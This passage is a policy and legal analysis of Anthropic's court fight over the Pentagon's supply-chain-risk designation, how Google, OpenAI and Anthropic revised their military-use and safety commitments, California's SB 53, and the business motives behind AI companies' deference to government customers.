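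Lin held that Anthropic was entitled to a permanent injunction and to have the designation and Hegseth's ban set aside. The government had appealed her temporary injunction in April, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

### Judge Katsas and the majority in Washington

On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the section 4713 designation, partly because it was reluctant to manage "how, and through whom" the Pentagon obtains AI in wartime. On 3 June, the Pentagon reviewed and reaffirmed the designation, and Anthropic filed a second petition to protect its position (Foretek, 2026, *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation*). The court combined the cases, and on 25 September, Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, rejected both petitions.

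Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for finding a risk. He relied on the refusals trained into Claude and on a dispute over whether Anthropic's terms barred using the model in an overseas operation, which had left the Pentagon unsure that Claude "would perform as needed and intended".

He also described the "constitution" that Anthropic uses in training, a statement of general principles including respect for privacy and political freedom. A customer would find it much harder to predict how a model will apply broad principles to an unfamiliar order during a battle than to read a list of forbidden uses in advance. This unpredictability is probably the best argument for the majority's result, and it holds even if nobody at Anthropic wishes the Pentagon any harm.

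The problem with this argument is that it applies to every other AI company too. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that at the hearing in May, Katsas suggested setting aside the "crazy rhetoric" and the fear of a kill switch, because the government would still be worried that "the model is unpredictable". Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes Rao calling the technology "a fundamental black box". OpenAI, Google and xAI also train their models to refuse some requests, and nobody can fully predict what those models will do. If unpredictability and trained refusals are enough to justify a designation, the Pentagon could designate any of these companies.

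The evidence about Claude was weaker than Katsas's summary suggests. The refusals in the California record involved the CDC's commercial version of Claude, and Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to Claude's use in the operation. Katsas could still reply that a customer may reasonably worry before anything goes wrong, especially during a war.

Katsas rejected the free speech claim because he thought the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term the Pentagon considered essential, not for supporting AI regulation. Hegseth's ultimatum gives this view some support, since it concerned the contract term and came before Amodei's public refusal. But the ultimatum also followed weeks of press coverage, so the timing alone does not show the motive.

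The two courts were also judging different actions. Lin ruled on Trump's and Hegseth's posts, which contained the most hostile language and went far beyond military purchasing. Katsas reviewed only Anthropic's exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain, which looks more like a customer's decision about what to buy. This explains only some of the disagreement. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the Pentagon's reasons in Washington came largely from the same memorandum by Michael, which complained about Anthropic's conduct in the press.

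Katsas held that the Pentagon could satisfy due process by notifying Anthropic promptly after excluding it and then giving it a fair chance to object. As Morse explains, the panel accepted that the Pentagon could act immediately on urgent security grounds, which Section 4713 expressly allows. By contrast, the Pentagon had failed to justify acting so quickly in the Hesai case, which the same court had decided five weeks earlier.

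A chance to object after a decision is less valuable than it sounds, because officials are unlikely to judge objections impartially once they have announced the decision and defended it in court. By the time the Pentagon reviewed its decision in June, it had spent three months defending the decision in court and had stopped claiming there that Anthropic could interfere with deployed models. It still kept the designation, though it may have had other good reasons.

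### Judge Henderson's dissent

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Bloomberg Government reports that at the May hearing she had called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach" and saw no evidence of malice by Anthropic. Malice matters if the law's phrase "otherwise manipulate" covers only conduct that resembles sabotage. On that reading, the law would not apply to a company that announces its limits, trains its model openly and offers to help its customer find a replacement, however inconvenient its product is.

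According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary of the D.C. Circuit case, Henderson argued that Anthropic "did fall within" the definition of a supply chain risk. The word "not" is probably missing, since the argument as written would agree with the majority on the main statutory question and contradict her remarks at the hearing.

### The petition for a rehearing

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the majority had given the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors "absent any evidence of hostility or bad motive", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). It also argued that Hegseth had skipped the notice Congress required, and that the decision conflicted with Lin's ruling and with earlier rulings by the Supreme Court and the D.C. Circuit.

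In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's words point to a different kind of threat. This criticism is persuasive on "manipulate", which comes straight after "sabotage" and "maliciously". It is less persuasive on "any person", because Congress already had a law about adversaries and chose broader wording for the new one.

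Full courts rarely rehear cases, but Morse expects this one will because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. The petition was still undecided when he wrote on 20 November. If the judges agree to rehear the case, they will normally cancel the panel's judgment, but Anthropic will stay excluded unless they also suspend the designation.

### What a supplier risks by refusing a term

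Neither ruling gives a company the right to keep the government as a customer. Lin wrote that the Pentagon is "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice", and her orders do not require any agency to buy or keep using Claude. The courts disagree about what else the government may do to a company after deciding not to buy from it.

Suppose a software company sells $20 million a year directly to the Pentagon. It also sells $80 million to defence contractors for Pentagon projects, and $300 million to the same contractors for civilian work. The Pentagon demands a clause permitting any lawful use of the software, and the company refuses.

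| What the government does | Yearly sales at risk | Position after the rulings |
|---|---|---|
| Buys from another company | $20 million | Allowed by both courts |
| Excludes the company under section 4713 | $100 million | Allowed by the D.C. Circuit on facts like Anthropic's |
| Bans contractors from all dealings with it | $400 million | Struck down by Lin, and the government concedes that no law permits it |

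Under Lin's approach, the company should expect to lose the $20 million. It can explain its refusal in public, and the government would need real evidence of possible sabotage to go further under section 3252. But an agency can quietly pass over a company for its next contract, and the company may never be able to prove why. Hegseth and Trump made Anthropic's case much easier by posting their reasons online.

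Under the D.C. Circuit's approach, the company could lose the $80 million as well, and it might lose it even if it kept quiet, because the court treated the refusal itself as a lawful ground for exclusion. The ruling also gives companies a reason to weaken their technical safeguards. Katsas counted Claude's trained restrictions as evidence of risk, so the Pentagon would have less evidence of risk against a company that put its red lines only in a contract, but that company's limits would depend entirely on the customer's honesty.

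The safest time to refuse may be before the first sale. The majority was concerned with the "continued integration" of Claude into Pentagon systems, and if the Pentagon doesn't use a company's product, there is little risk that the company will fail it during an operation. But section 4713 requires only a risk, so even an early refusal is not completely safe.

TechNet (2026) and three other trade associations told the D.C. Circuit that the Pentagon had ignored section 4713's procedure and in effect barred a company from government work without the process normally required. They also argued that a dispute with one supplier did not justify the burden on the rest of the industry. A contractor may have built Claude into several products, or used it to write code years ago, and has to work out which of these uses the government objects to. One of the four associations, CCIA, which represents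 computer and communications companies, warned after the ruling in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that more kinds of conduct could now count as a supply chain risk. Its president, Matt Schruers, had complained to the Associated Press in April of "substantial business uncertainty".

The government replies that Anthropic is a special case. Government lawyer Sharon Swingle told the D.C. Circuit that the main issue was trust, citing Anthropic's "increasingly hostile posture" and a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios. She said the Pentagon had chosen a designation over a milder measure because it had to act quickly. In California, the government also argued that courts should defer heavily to the Pentagon because predicting supply chain risks is part of its expertise.

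This should reassure only suppliers with no red lines. A company with one limit can add another, and officials may regard any public defence of a limit as hostile. Judges do know less than the Pentagon about military risk, as the government says, but Just Security argues that courts should still ask whether the penalty fits the risk the law was meant to address and whether the record supports the official explanation. A judge needs no military expertise to notice that a ban covers agencies with no security role, or that officials wrote their analysis after announcing the decision.

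Even Thayer, who filed a brief supporting the government in Washington, agreed with Lin that national security "cannot become a phrase that ends judicial review". He disagreed with her about what a military customer may demand. Congress could settle the matter by amending section 4713 to either require evidence of malice or state that refusing a contract term can be enough.

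## Changing or withdrawing a commitment

A company can weaken or remove a limit by rewriting it, without any threat or lawsuit. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have all loosened published commitments since the start of 2024, and no government ordered them to. Some revisions are sensible, because a rule written for a chatbot may not suit a model that can also run software or help plan a mission. To tell a sensible revision from a retreat, an outsider can compare the old wording with the new and ask whether the stated reason justifies the whole change.

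### Google's pledges on weapons and surveillance

Google wrote its first limits on military work because of Project Maven, the Pentagon programme that used its AI to analyse drone footage. *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (Kelleher, 2018) reports that thousands of employees signed a petition in April 2018 asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the work, and that dozens resigned the next month. Digital Trends put the signatures at more than 4,000. Google then said it would not renew the contract, and on 7 June Pichai published principles he called "concrete standards that will actively govern our research and product development".

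Google's *AI Principles* listed technologies the company would not design or deploy. The list ruled out weapons and other technology whose "principal purpose or implementation" is to injure people or directly help injure them. It also ruled out surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms" and technology whose purpose contravenes widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. More broadly, it banned technology likely to cause overall harm, except where the benefits substantially outweighed the risks. Google added that the list "may evolve".

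These pledges still left room for a lot of military work. Pichai said Google would keep helping armed forces with cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue, according to Inquirer's *Google rules out using artificial intelligence for weapons*. The pledges might not have ruled out Maven, since Google could have argued that the main purpose of software that labels objects in a video is to save analysts' time. The employees' protest ended Google's part in the programme before the principles existed.

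On 4 February 2025, Google removed the whole list. Love, Solon and Alba (2025) established the change in *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles* by comparing the page with earlier screenshots. When they asked Google about it, a spokesperson sent them a blog post published that day.

That post, Google's *Responsible AI*, is mostly about the company's annual progress report. Near the end, Google replaced the old principles with three general aims: bold innovation, responsible development and deployment, and collaborative progress. It promised to "stay consistent with" widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, and to assess whether the benefits of each project substantially outweigh the risks. The post does not contain the words "weapons" or "surveillance".

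Google's 2018 pledge ruled out software that guides armed drones before anyone knew what a contract would be worth, whereas the 2025 principles leave the decision until an offer arrives. If a defence ministry offered $500 million for such software now, Google's managers would have to weigh the benefits, which now include supporting national security, against the risks, knowing how much the company would be paid.

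Google justified the change by saying that AI had become a general-purpose technology, that bodies such as the G7 had published common standards, and that "democracies should lead" in a global competition over AI. Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) pointed out that the change came weeks after Pichai attended President Trump's inauguration. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a US advocacy group, called the change a broken promise in *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025). Google won its Pentagon contract five months after the change. In a later report, Google (2026) said the change reflected its "latest understanding of the opportunities and risks" of AI.

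### OpenAI's ban on military use

Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy banned activity with a high risk of physical harm, and gave "weapons development" and "military and warfare" as examples. On that day OpenAI replaced this with a rule against using its service to harm yourself or others. The new rule still listed developing or using weapons as an example, but no longer listed "military and warfare". OpenAI did not announce the deletion. The Intercept made it public in *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024).

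OpenAI first said it wanted a policy that was clearer and easier to remember. Its spokesperson, Niko Felix, then declined to say whether the new rule covered all military use, which left the policy less clear on the most important point. He gave a better reason in a later email, saying that OpenAI wanted to pursue some national security work, such as cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Engadget's *OpenAI's policy no longer explicitly bans the use of its technology* reported that this work had already begun.

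Heidy Khlaaf, an AI safety engineer, told The Intercept that OpenAI's old policy had flatly prohibited military use, while the new one emphasised flexibility and legality. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology at Lancaster University, thought the new policy could allow OpenAI to support military operations as long as nobody used its models for weapons development, narrowly defined.

The old ban may not have prevented much. In 2023, OpenAI would not tell The Intercept whether it would enforce the ban, and judging by custom chatbots on its platform, US military staff already seemed to be using ChatGPT for paperwork. But deleting the ban allowed much more than paperwork and cybersecurity. In October 2024, OpenAI welcomed President Biden's memorandum on AI and national security, and The Hill's *OpenAI outlines national security approach* quotes the company's argument that AI can "strengthen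 democratic values" or undermine them. By February 2026, just over two years after deleting the ban, OpenAI was selling to the Pentagon for "all lawful purposes".

OpenAI revised its position again on 8 July 2026, when it published principles for its national security work. It had consulted employees and David Kris, an outside national security expert, according to its *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026). The company said the principles applied to its existing Pentagon agreement and were consistent with the three red lines it had announced in February.

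OpenAI's July principles appear to weaken its February red line that nobody may use its technology to direct autonomous weapons. In the new principles, OpenAI refuses to support weapons that choose and attack targets on their own, unless people have given "appropriate levels of human authorization" and set limits on the operation. It adds that appropriate judgment "does not require a human decision on every discrete system action", as long as people decide matters such as the type of target, the area and the duration. The commander in the earlier example, who sends a drone to attack one class of enemy warship in one stretch of sea for two hours, has decided all three. OpenAI would give such a system "heightened scrutiny", but its principles no longer clearly forbid it. Its public promise is now closer to its contract, which restricted autonomous weapons only where existing rules required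 human control.

The July text on surveillance is stronger in one respect, because it protects everyone within a government's jurisdiction, including the German student in Boston mentioned earlier. But OpenAI defines the surveillance it forbids partly as "unauthorized or unconstrained" monitoring, so an agency could argue that the ban doesn't cover a programme its own lawyers have approved.

In October 2026, OpenAI also rewrote its general usage policy, effective 20 November. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) forbid national security, intelligence and law enforcement uses unless the company has reviewed and approved them. They also forbid developing or using weapons, including conventional ones, but OpenAI can grant a partner an exception in writing. The wording is stricter than that of the January 2024 policy, but what a soldier may do in practice depends on exceptions that the public can't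 read.

### Anthropic's exceptions for governments

Anthropic loosened its limits by adding exceptions to a ban instead of deleting it. It announced a new usage policy in *Updating our Usage Policy* (2024) on 10 May 2024, and the policy took effect on 6 June. The *Usage Policy* (2024) forbade all customers to design weapons, track people's location without their consent or use Claude for "battlefield management applications". But it let Anthropic agree on different restrictions with certain governments if, "in Anthropic's judgment", the contract and safeguards were adequate to limit the harm.

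Anthropic's *Expanding access to Claude for government* described the first such exceptions. Selected agencies could use Claude for legally authorised foreign intelligence analysis, for example to combat human trafficking or to give early warning of military activity. The bans on weapons, censorship, disinformation and malicious cyber operations remained. Anthropic described both the new permission and the remaining bans, which gave outsiders a much better idea of what had changed than OpenAI had given them a few months earlier.

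Later exceptions were harder to follow. In December 2025, Anthropic's help page *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* still gave foreign intelligence as its example and said the other bans remained, including those on weapons use and malicious cyber operations. By the next month, Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed offensive cyber operations. The help page may have been literally accurate, because Anthropic could say that a lawful military operation is not "malicious", but few readers would have guessed from it that the company was allowing offensive cyber operations.

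On the same page, Anthropic said that before granting an exception it considers whether the model suits the task, what the agency may legally do, how willing the agency is to keep talking to Anthropic, what safeguards exist, and how much independent and democratic oversight the agency has. These criteria are sensible, and they do not include the price of the contract. But Anthropic does not say who applies them, and it has not published its assessment of any particular agency.

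### What became of the pledge to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) covers catastrophic risks from the models themselves, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, and has no rules about what a government customer may do. It is still relevant because it was the company's best-known promise, and Anthropic withdrew the central part of it.

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), from September 2023, Anthropic promised stricter safeguards as its models became more dangerous. If its models improved faster than its safeguards, the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. The promise always had an exception, which Anthropic widened in 2024. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund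 for the research organisation GovAI, traces the wording through the versions.

Suppose Anthropic is about to finish a model that crosses one of its danger thresholds. Its safeguards aren't ready, and a careless rival is about to cross the same threshold.

| Version | Would Anthropic have to stop? |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | Yes, except in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe |
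| October 2024 | Not necessarily. It could relax its safeguards if the rival lacked equivalent ones, and would press the US government to regulate |
| February 2026 | No. It would have to publish its assessment of the risk |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0, keeps a duty to delay in two situations. One is when Anthropic has, or is about to have, a highly capable model and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The other is when there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the catastrophic risk, in which case Anthropic must match them. Neither duty applies if even one close competitor is careless, which is when a pause would put Anthropic at the greatest disadvantage.

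In April, Anthropic added a clarification that it "remain[s] free" to pause whenever it thinks this is appropriate (Anthropic, 2026, version history). This did not restore any obligation, since any company is free to stop its own work.

Anthropic's main reason for the change was that if one company pauses alone, less careful developers set the pace. It admitted that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) added that its tests could not clearly establish whether a model had crossed a threshold, that US politics had turned against regulation, and that no company could meet some of the highest security standards alone. It told Business Insider that the decision reflected "heightened competition", according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*.

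The company kept its existing safeguards and added new duties. It must now publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months. If the company relies heavily on the argument that rivals are creating the same risks anyway, the report needs approval from both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees that helps choose the board. The company also publishes a list of safety goals, but says these are not "hard commitments".

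People disagreed about whether Anthropic's change was a betrayal. thezvi reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who followed the company closely thought it had broken its commitments. Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to prefer it to a promise the company would not keep. They argue that the old rule gave Anthropic a reason to deny that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it could trigger an expensive pause. They also fault Anthropic for letting people believe the pledge was more binding than it was.

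The new policy took effect on 24 February 2026, the day Hegseth gave Amodei his ultimatum. It does not address the Pentagon's demands, and a rewrite of this size must have begun well before that meeting. Two days later, Anthropic refused to give up its two red lines. The company dropped one famous promise and kept another in the same week, so its record on one kind of limit is a poor basis for predicting what it will do about another.

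### The reasons companies give

The companies' explanations fall into five types, and each depends on facts that an outsider can look for.

Anthropic's main reason was that rivals will act anyway. When a government wants a forbidden use, the best evidence for this is a competitor that can supply the same thing just as well and as soon, as when Palantir took over the Maven contract. The Pentagon's search for a replacement for Claude is weaker evidence, because although OpenAI signed almost at once, moving the classified work took more than half a year. A refusal can therefore delay a use even when it doesn't prevent it.

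The argument also tends to be self-fulfilling, because each company that gives way becomes a rival that the next can cite. Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that adopted safety frameworks after Anthropic published its own, and they worry that some will now use Anthropic's retreat to excuse their own retreats. The argument does not remove a supplier's complicity in what its customer does, either.

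Google and OpenAI both argued that democracies must lead in AI. To justify dropping a limit this way, a company would have to show that the limit was keeping a democracy from doing something it legitimately needs to do. Defending a base against drones might qualify, but secretly profiling its own citizens does not help a democracy resist a dictatorship. The argument also supports an exception for democratic governments more than a general repeal, yet Google removed its pledges for all customers. OpenAI's July principles are more careful, since they make democratic governance and human rights part of the decision. But OpenAI accepts that some important US partners "may not fit neatly within a democracy-based framework" and that strategic alignment may count in their favour. Selling surveillance tools to such a partner would be strong evidence against OpenAI's own justification.

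The complaint that an old rule was too broad is the easiest to check. The company should be able to name harmless or valuable work that the rule blocked, and the new rule should allow that work and little else. OpenAI's ban on "military and warfare" could well have blocked the DARPA cybersecurity project, but a short exception for defensive cybersecurity would have solved that problem, so OpenAI changed more than it needed to. Anthropic's exception for foreign intelligence was much closer to the need the company described.

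A company may also say that better safeguards now exist. OpenAI gave changes in safeguards as one reason for its July principles. A company that makes this claim should support it with test results from before and after the improvement, in the setting where the customer will use the model, preferably checked by someone outside the company. Outsiders can infer little about how well a safeguard works on a classified network from how well it works on the public version of ChatGPT. OpenAI writes that in highly sensitive settings its visibility "may appropriately be limited", which is a reason for more caution there.

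The last justification is that a company has to take part to have influence. OpenAI says its work with agencies can help them understand what AI can't yet do reliably, and Anthropic says a developer that falls behind loses its ability to do safety research. A company that relies on this justification should be able to name a decision that officials changed because of its advice. The sentence on purchased data that OpenAI won in March 2026 is a possible example, although the public criticism probably helped. If a supplier has worked with an agency for years and can't name one practice it changed or one request it turned down, it has probably had little influence. Influence also depends on being able to leave, so a company that would accept any terms to stay has less of it.

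### Tests for a fair revision

A company can have a good reason for changing an ethical limit and still change it unfairly. Four tests of the process would help outsiders judge whether the change was fair without knowing anyone's motives.

A company should give notice before a change takes effect, so that employees, customers and critics can object before it signs a contract that relies on the new wording. This is practical, since Anthropic gave 27 days' notice of its usage policy in 2024 and OpenAI gave 30 days' notice in October 2026. The company should also publish its reasons, including the words it is removing and the uses it will now allow.

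A company should set the conditions for changing a commitment before it knows which answer will be profitable. For example, it could promise to reconsider its ban on autonomous weapons once independent tests show that its model makes no more targeting errors than a trained operator. Amodei has said that Anthropic's models and the oversight of them must improve, so if Anthropic later drops its red line on autonomous weapons, outsiders can ask for evidence that they have. He has not said what error rate would be good enough.

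Finally, someone outside sales should decide whether to change or withdraw a commitment. Managers with a revenue target will find it hard to judge fairly whether a limit that blocks a large contract is still necessary.

Here is how the two revisions of February 2025 and February 2026 compare.

| Test | Google's AI principles | Anthropic's pledge to pause |
|---|---|---|
| Advance notice | Failed. Google explained the change the day it made it | Failed. The policy took effect the day Anthropic published it |
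| Published reasons | Mostly failed. Google gave general reasons but did not mention the weapons or surveillance pledges | Mostly passed. Anthropic explained the new approach at length, but its announcement did not mention the pause |
| Conditions set beforehand | Failed. Google had said only that its list "may evolve" | Partly passed. The 2024 version had a condition about rivals, but Anthropic did not claim that they had met it |
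| Separate decision-maker | Unknown. Google's post does not identify who decided | Partly passed. The board must approve changes after consulting the trust, but the chief executive helps to propose them |

Anthropic did considerably better, mainly because it had written rules for changing its rules. Its worst result was on notice. Its policy only requires it to publish a revision by the day it takes effect, so it could comply without giving any advance warning. Its result on conditions is partly defensible, because waiting for a careless rival to appear before using the exception would have meant announcing the retreat at the most dangerous moment.

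These tests cover only how a company changes a limit. A company could pass all four and still abandon a limit it should have kept, or fail them all while correcting an obvious mistake.

### The White House commitments

A company can also leave a promise in place and do little to keep it. In 2023, the Biden White House persuaded 15 AI companies to sign eight voluntary commitments on matters such as safety testing and security, and Apple joined in 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked how well all 16 companies had kept these commitments.

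The researchers divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company reports its model's limitations. They looked for evidence in documents each company had published by 31 December 2024, ignoring leaks and press reports. Two of the researchers separately answered every question for every company, giving 480 answers each. They agreed on 363, or about 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

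| Company | Score |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% |
| Anthropic | 80% |
| Google | 77% |
| Microsoft | 73% |
| Amazon, Meta | 67% |
| IBM | 53% |
| Nvidia, Salesforce | 50% |
| Cohere | 43% |
| Adobe, Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI | 37% |
| Apple | 13% |

The companies averaged about 53%. They did worst on protecting their model weights, the files that contain a trained model and that a thief would need in order to copy it. Eleven scored zero on this commitment, and the other five scored at most 66.7% each. Wang and colleagues give the average as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, but only the lower figure is possible given those scores.

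A low score does not prove that a company broke its word, because most of the commitments did not require companies to publish what they had done, and there are good reasons to keep some security measures secret. A high score can also overstate what a company did. Fourteen of the 16 got full marks for labelling AI-made images and sound, in many cases because they made no models that produce either. The researchers also gave credit for any constructive step, even if the company did something else that worked against it. They blame much of the difficulty on vague promises, such as "advancing privacy", and recommend that companies publish a report within about six months showing how they have kept each commitment.

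The study provides even less evidence about limits on government customers, because none of the eight commitments required a company to refuse any particular use of its AI. Google, which had the third-highest score, removed its pledges on weapons and surveillance five weeks after the researchers stopped collecting evidence.

### California's SB 53

Companies faced no penalty for breaking the White House commitments. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, makes some safety promises legally binding. According to Gizmodo's *Anthropic Wants to Be the One Good AI Company in Trump’s America*, Anthropic was the only major AI company to support the state's safety bill.

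The law's main duties apply to developers that have trained a model using an exceptionally large amount of computing power and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish and follow a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, including for materially false statements about a company's compliance with its framework. For the smallest company covered, each penalty would be at most 0.2% of annual revenue, so the publicity may deter it more than the fine.

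Under SB 53, a company writes its own framework and can change it without anyone's permission. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but it doesn't have to give advance notice. For example, suppose a company promises that outside experts will test every new model for its ability to help build biological weapons. If it releases a model without the test, it breaks the law. If it deletes the promise the day before releasing the untested model, it has probably complied, provided that it explains the deletion within 30 days and its framework still meets the law's other requirements.

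The legally enforceable document may also differ from the one the public knows. Anthropic says it meets its legal duties through a separate Frontier Compliance Framework and keeps the RSP as a voluntary policy. Removing the pledge to pause from the RSP therefore did not necessarily change the legally binding framework. The ban on materially false or misleading statements could still apply to the RSP's statements about catastrophic risk.

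SB 53 barely applies to government use of AI. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. Profiling a city's residents from purchased phone records would normally do neither. The definition also excludes lawful activity by the federal government, which is what a red line is meant to restrict. If SB 53 strictly conflicts with a company's contract with a federal agency, the contract prevails.

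An unlawful attack by an autonomous weapon might still count as a catastrophic risk, because the definition includes killings by a model without meaningful human oversight. Even then, the company would only have to address the risk in its framework, and it could still sell the model. A company that wanted California to enforce its red lines could try writing them into the framework. But the attorney general would probably struggle to apply them to a lawful federal programme, and the company could remove them at any time.

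## Judging whether compliance serves contracts and protection

Companies can rewrite most of their limits whenever they like, so their reasons for doing so matter. Critics of the compliance-first stance say companies present obedience to an elected government as a principle while using it to win contracts, favourable regulation and safety from reprisal.

A selfish motive wouldn't make deferring to the government wrong, because the democratic argument for deference is no weaker when a contractor profits from it. Motive is more useful for predicting what a company will do next. A company that defers out of conviction should keep deferring when an administration it dislikes asks for something expensive, but one that defers for gain should stop once it no longer benefits. Similarly, a company might keep a red line only as long as its customers admire it.

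### The charge and the companies' answers

Amodei made the bluntest version of the charge in his leaked memo. According to The Decoder, he told staff that the Trump administration disliked Anthropic because the company had not donated to Trump or given him "dictator-style praise", and because it had supported AI regulation. He said OpenAI's leaders had donated to Trump and praised him. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO apologizes for leaked memo calling OpenAI staff ‘gullible’* that Amodei soon said the memo did not reflect his "careful or considered views".

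Campaign Legal Center, a nonprofit that works on election law, makes a broader version of this charge in *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026). It counts more than $180 million that AI companies, executives and investors gave to political groups before the 2026 midterm elections. It also argues that the industry's earlier spending on Trump's incoming administration brought clear "returns" in influence over policy. It names Anthropic among the donors, so the charge also covers a company that refused the Pentagon.

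OpenAI gives different reasons for its agreement. It says the armed forces need strong AI models, and that it wanted to calm the conflict between the Pentagon and the AI companies. OpenAI asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every company and to try to settle with Anthropic, and told the government it opposed the supply chain risk designation. It also says it had stayed out of classified work until then because its safeguards were not ready. Altman also criticized Anthropic, saying it was "bad for society" when companies abandon democratic norms because they dislike who is in power.

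Some of this has support from thezvi, a critic who thinks OpenAI misdescribed its contract but still believes Altman was genuinely trying to calm things down. Google and xAI have said much less. Google, xAI and Anthropic did not answer The Intercept's questions about their Pentagon contracts.

The critics treat three possible motives as one: money from the contract, access to larger markets, and protection from the government. The evidence for each is very different, so they need to be judged separately.

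### The contract as a share of revenue

Each of the Pentagon's July 2025 awards was worth up to $200 million over two years, or an average of at most $100 million a year. In December 2026, Fortune, citing The Wall Street Journal, put OpenAI's annualized revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) at about $50 billion. $100 million is about 0.2% of that.

OpenAI was smaller when it signed, so a fairer comparison uses the revenue its managers knew about then. It reported annual recurring revenue of $10 billion in June 2025, a month before the original award. By the end of that year, two months before the classified agreement, the figure was more than $20 billion. The Decoder puts Anthropic's at $14 billion shortly before its break with the Pentagon. Alphabet, Google's parent, took in about $350 billion in 2024. xAI was far smaller, with revenue of $107 million in the third quarter of 2025,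 according to Bloomberg.

| Company and date | Yearly revenue | $100 million as a share |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, June 2025 | $10 billion | 1% |
| OpenAI, end of 2025 | Over $20 billion | Under 0.5% |
| OpenAI, late 2026 | $50 billion | 0.2% |
| Anthropic, early 2026 | $14 billion | 0.7% |
| Alphabet, 2024 | $350 billion | 0.03% |
| xAI, third quarter of 2025, times four | $0.43 billion | 23% |

A company would earn less than the ceiling, because the Pentagon does not have to spend all of it and classified work requires cleared staff. But OpenAI's February 2026 amendment may have raised the ceiling. If the amendment had raised it fivefold, the contract would have brought in at most $500 million a year, about 2.5% of OpenAI's revenue at the time.

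OpenAI and Google probably would not accept a public fight over surveillance for so small a share of sales. Direct revenue is a much more plausible motive for xAI. But the calculation covers only what the Pentagon pays under one contract. A company might sign a small deal because it leads to bigger ones, or because refusing it could be very expensive.

### Access to wider markets

AI companies were interested in selling to the Pentagon before any of these deals. Bowne (2023) surveyed and interviewed decision-makers at AI firms for *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security Through Collaborative Contracts*. He found that they saw the Pentagon as an attractive customer despite its procurement rules.

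The Pentagon's budget is nearly a trillion dollars a year. If it eventually spent half a percent of that, about $5 billion, on AI models, a supplier that won a fifth of the business would earn $1 billion a year, ten times the maximum under the 2025 award.

An early supplier also has an advantage because the customer builds its systems around the supplier's product. Toh and Mullins wrote in October 2026 that the military was relying more on OpenAI's models but still struggling to remove Claude from critical systems. Other agencies may follow the Pentagon's choice. The Decoder reports that the State Department and others began switching from Claude to OpenAI within days of Trump's order.

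The 2025 agreements also made the four companies advisers on the Pentagon's AI strategy, which gives them some influence over what the Pentagon will want to buy. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute told The Intercept that letting companies report on the risks of their own products is a conflict of interest. She said their forecasts tend to emphasise risks that suit them, such as an AI arms race. Her objection also applies to Anthropic, which signed an agreement with the same wording.

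A company can also lose customers by taking military work. After OpenAI signed its contract, some users boycotted ChatGPT, and Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's App Store. But the government market could grow a great deal, and OpenAI could reasonably have expected most of its users to forget the episode. OpenAI's desire for that market explains the agreement better than the contract's revenue does.

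### Protection from the government

Protection may be worth even more than contracts. Anthropic forecast that the government's measures would cost it $2 billion or more in 2026. If OpenAI's managers had thought that refusing the Pentagon carried a 10% risk of similar treatment, the expected loss would have been $200 million, twice the most the 2025 award could pay in a year. The 10% is invented, but managers had good reason to take the risk seriously after seeing what happened to Anthropic.

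The timing of OpenAI's agreement fits this motive, but it fits other explanations too. Talks began the day after Hegseth's ultimatum and ended on the day of the punishment. OpenAI may have been trying to take a rival's business, or it may have been trying to calm the dispute, as it says, which it would have had to do that week.

OpenAI asked that everyone get the same terms, and its policy lead, Connie LaRossa, said the company was working to get the designation removed. Both are some evidence against the idea that OpenAI wanted to displace Anthropic, but it gave up little by doing either. It could have helped Anthropic far more by waiting a week before signing, which would have left Hegseth without a ready replacement.

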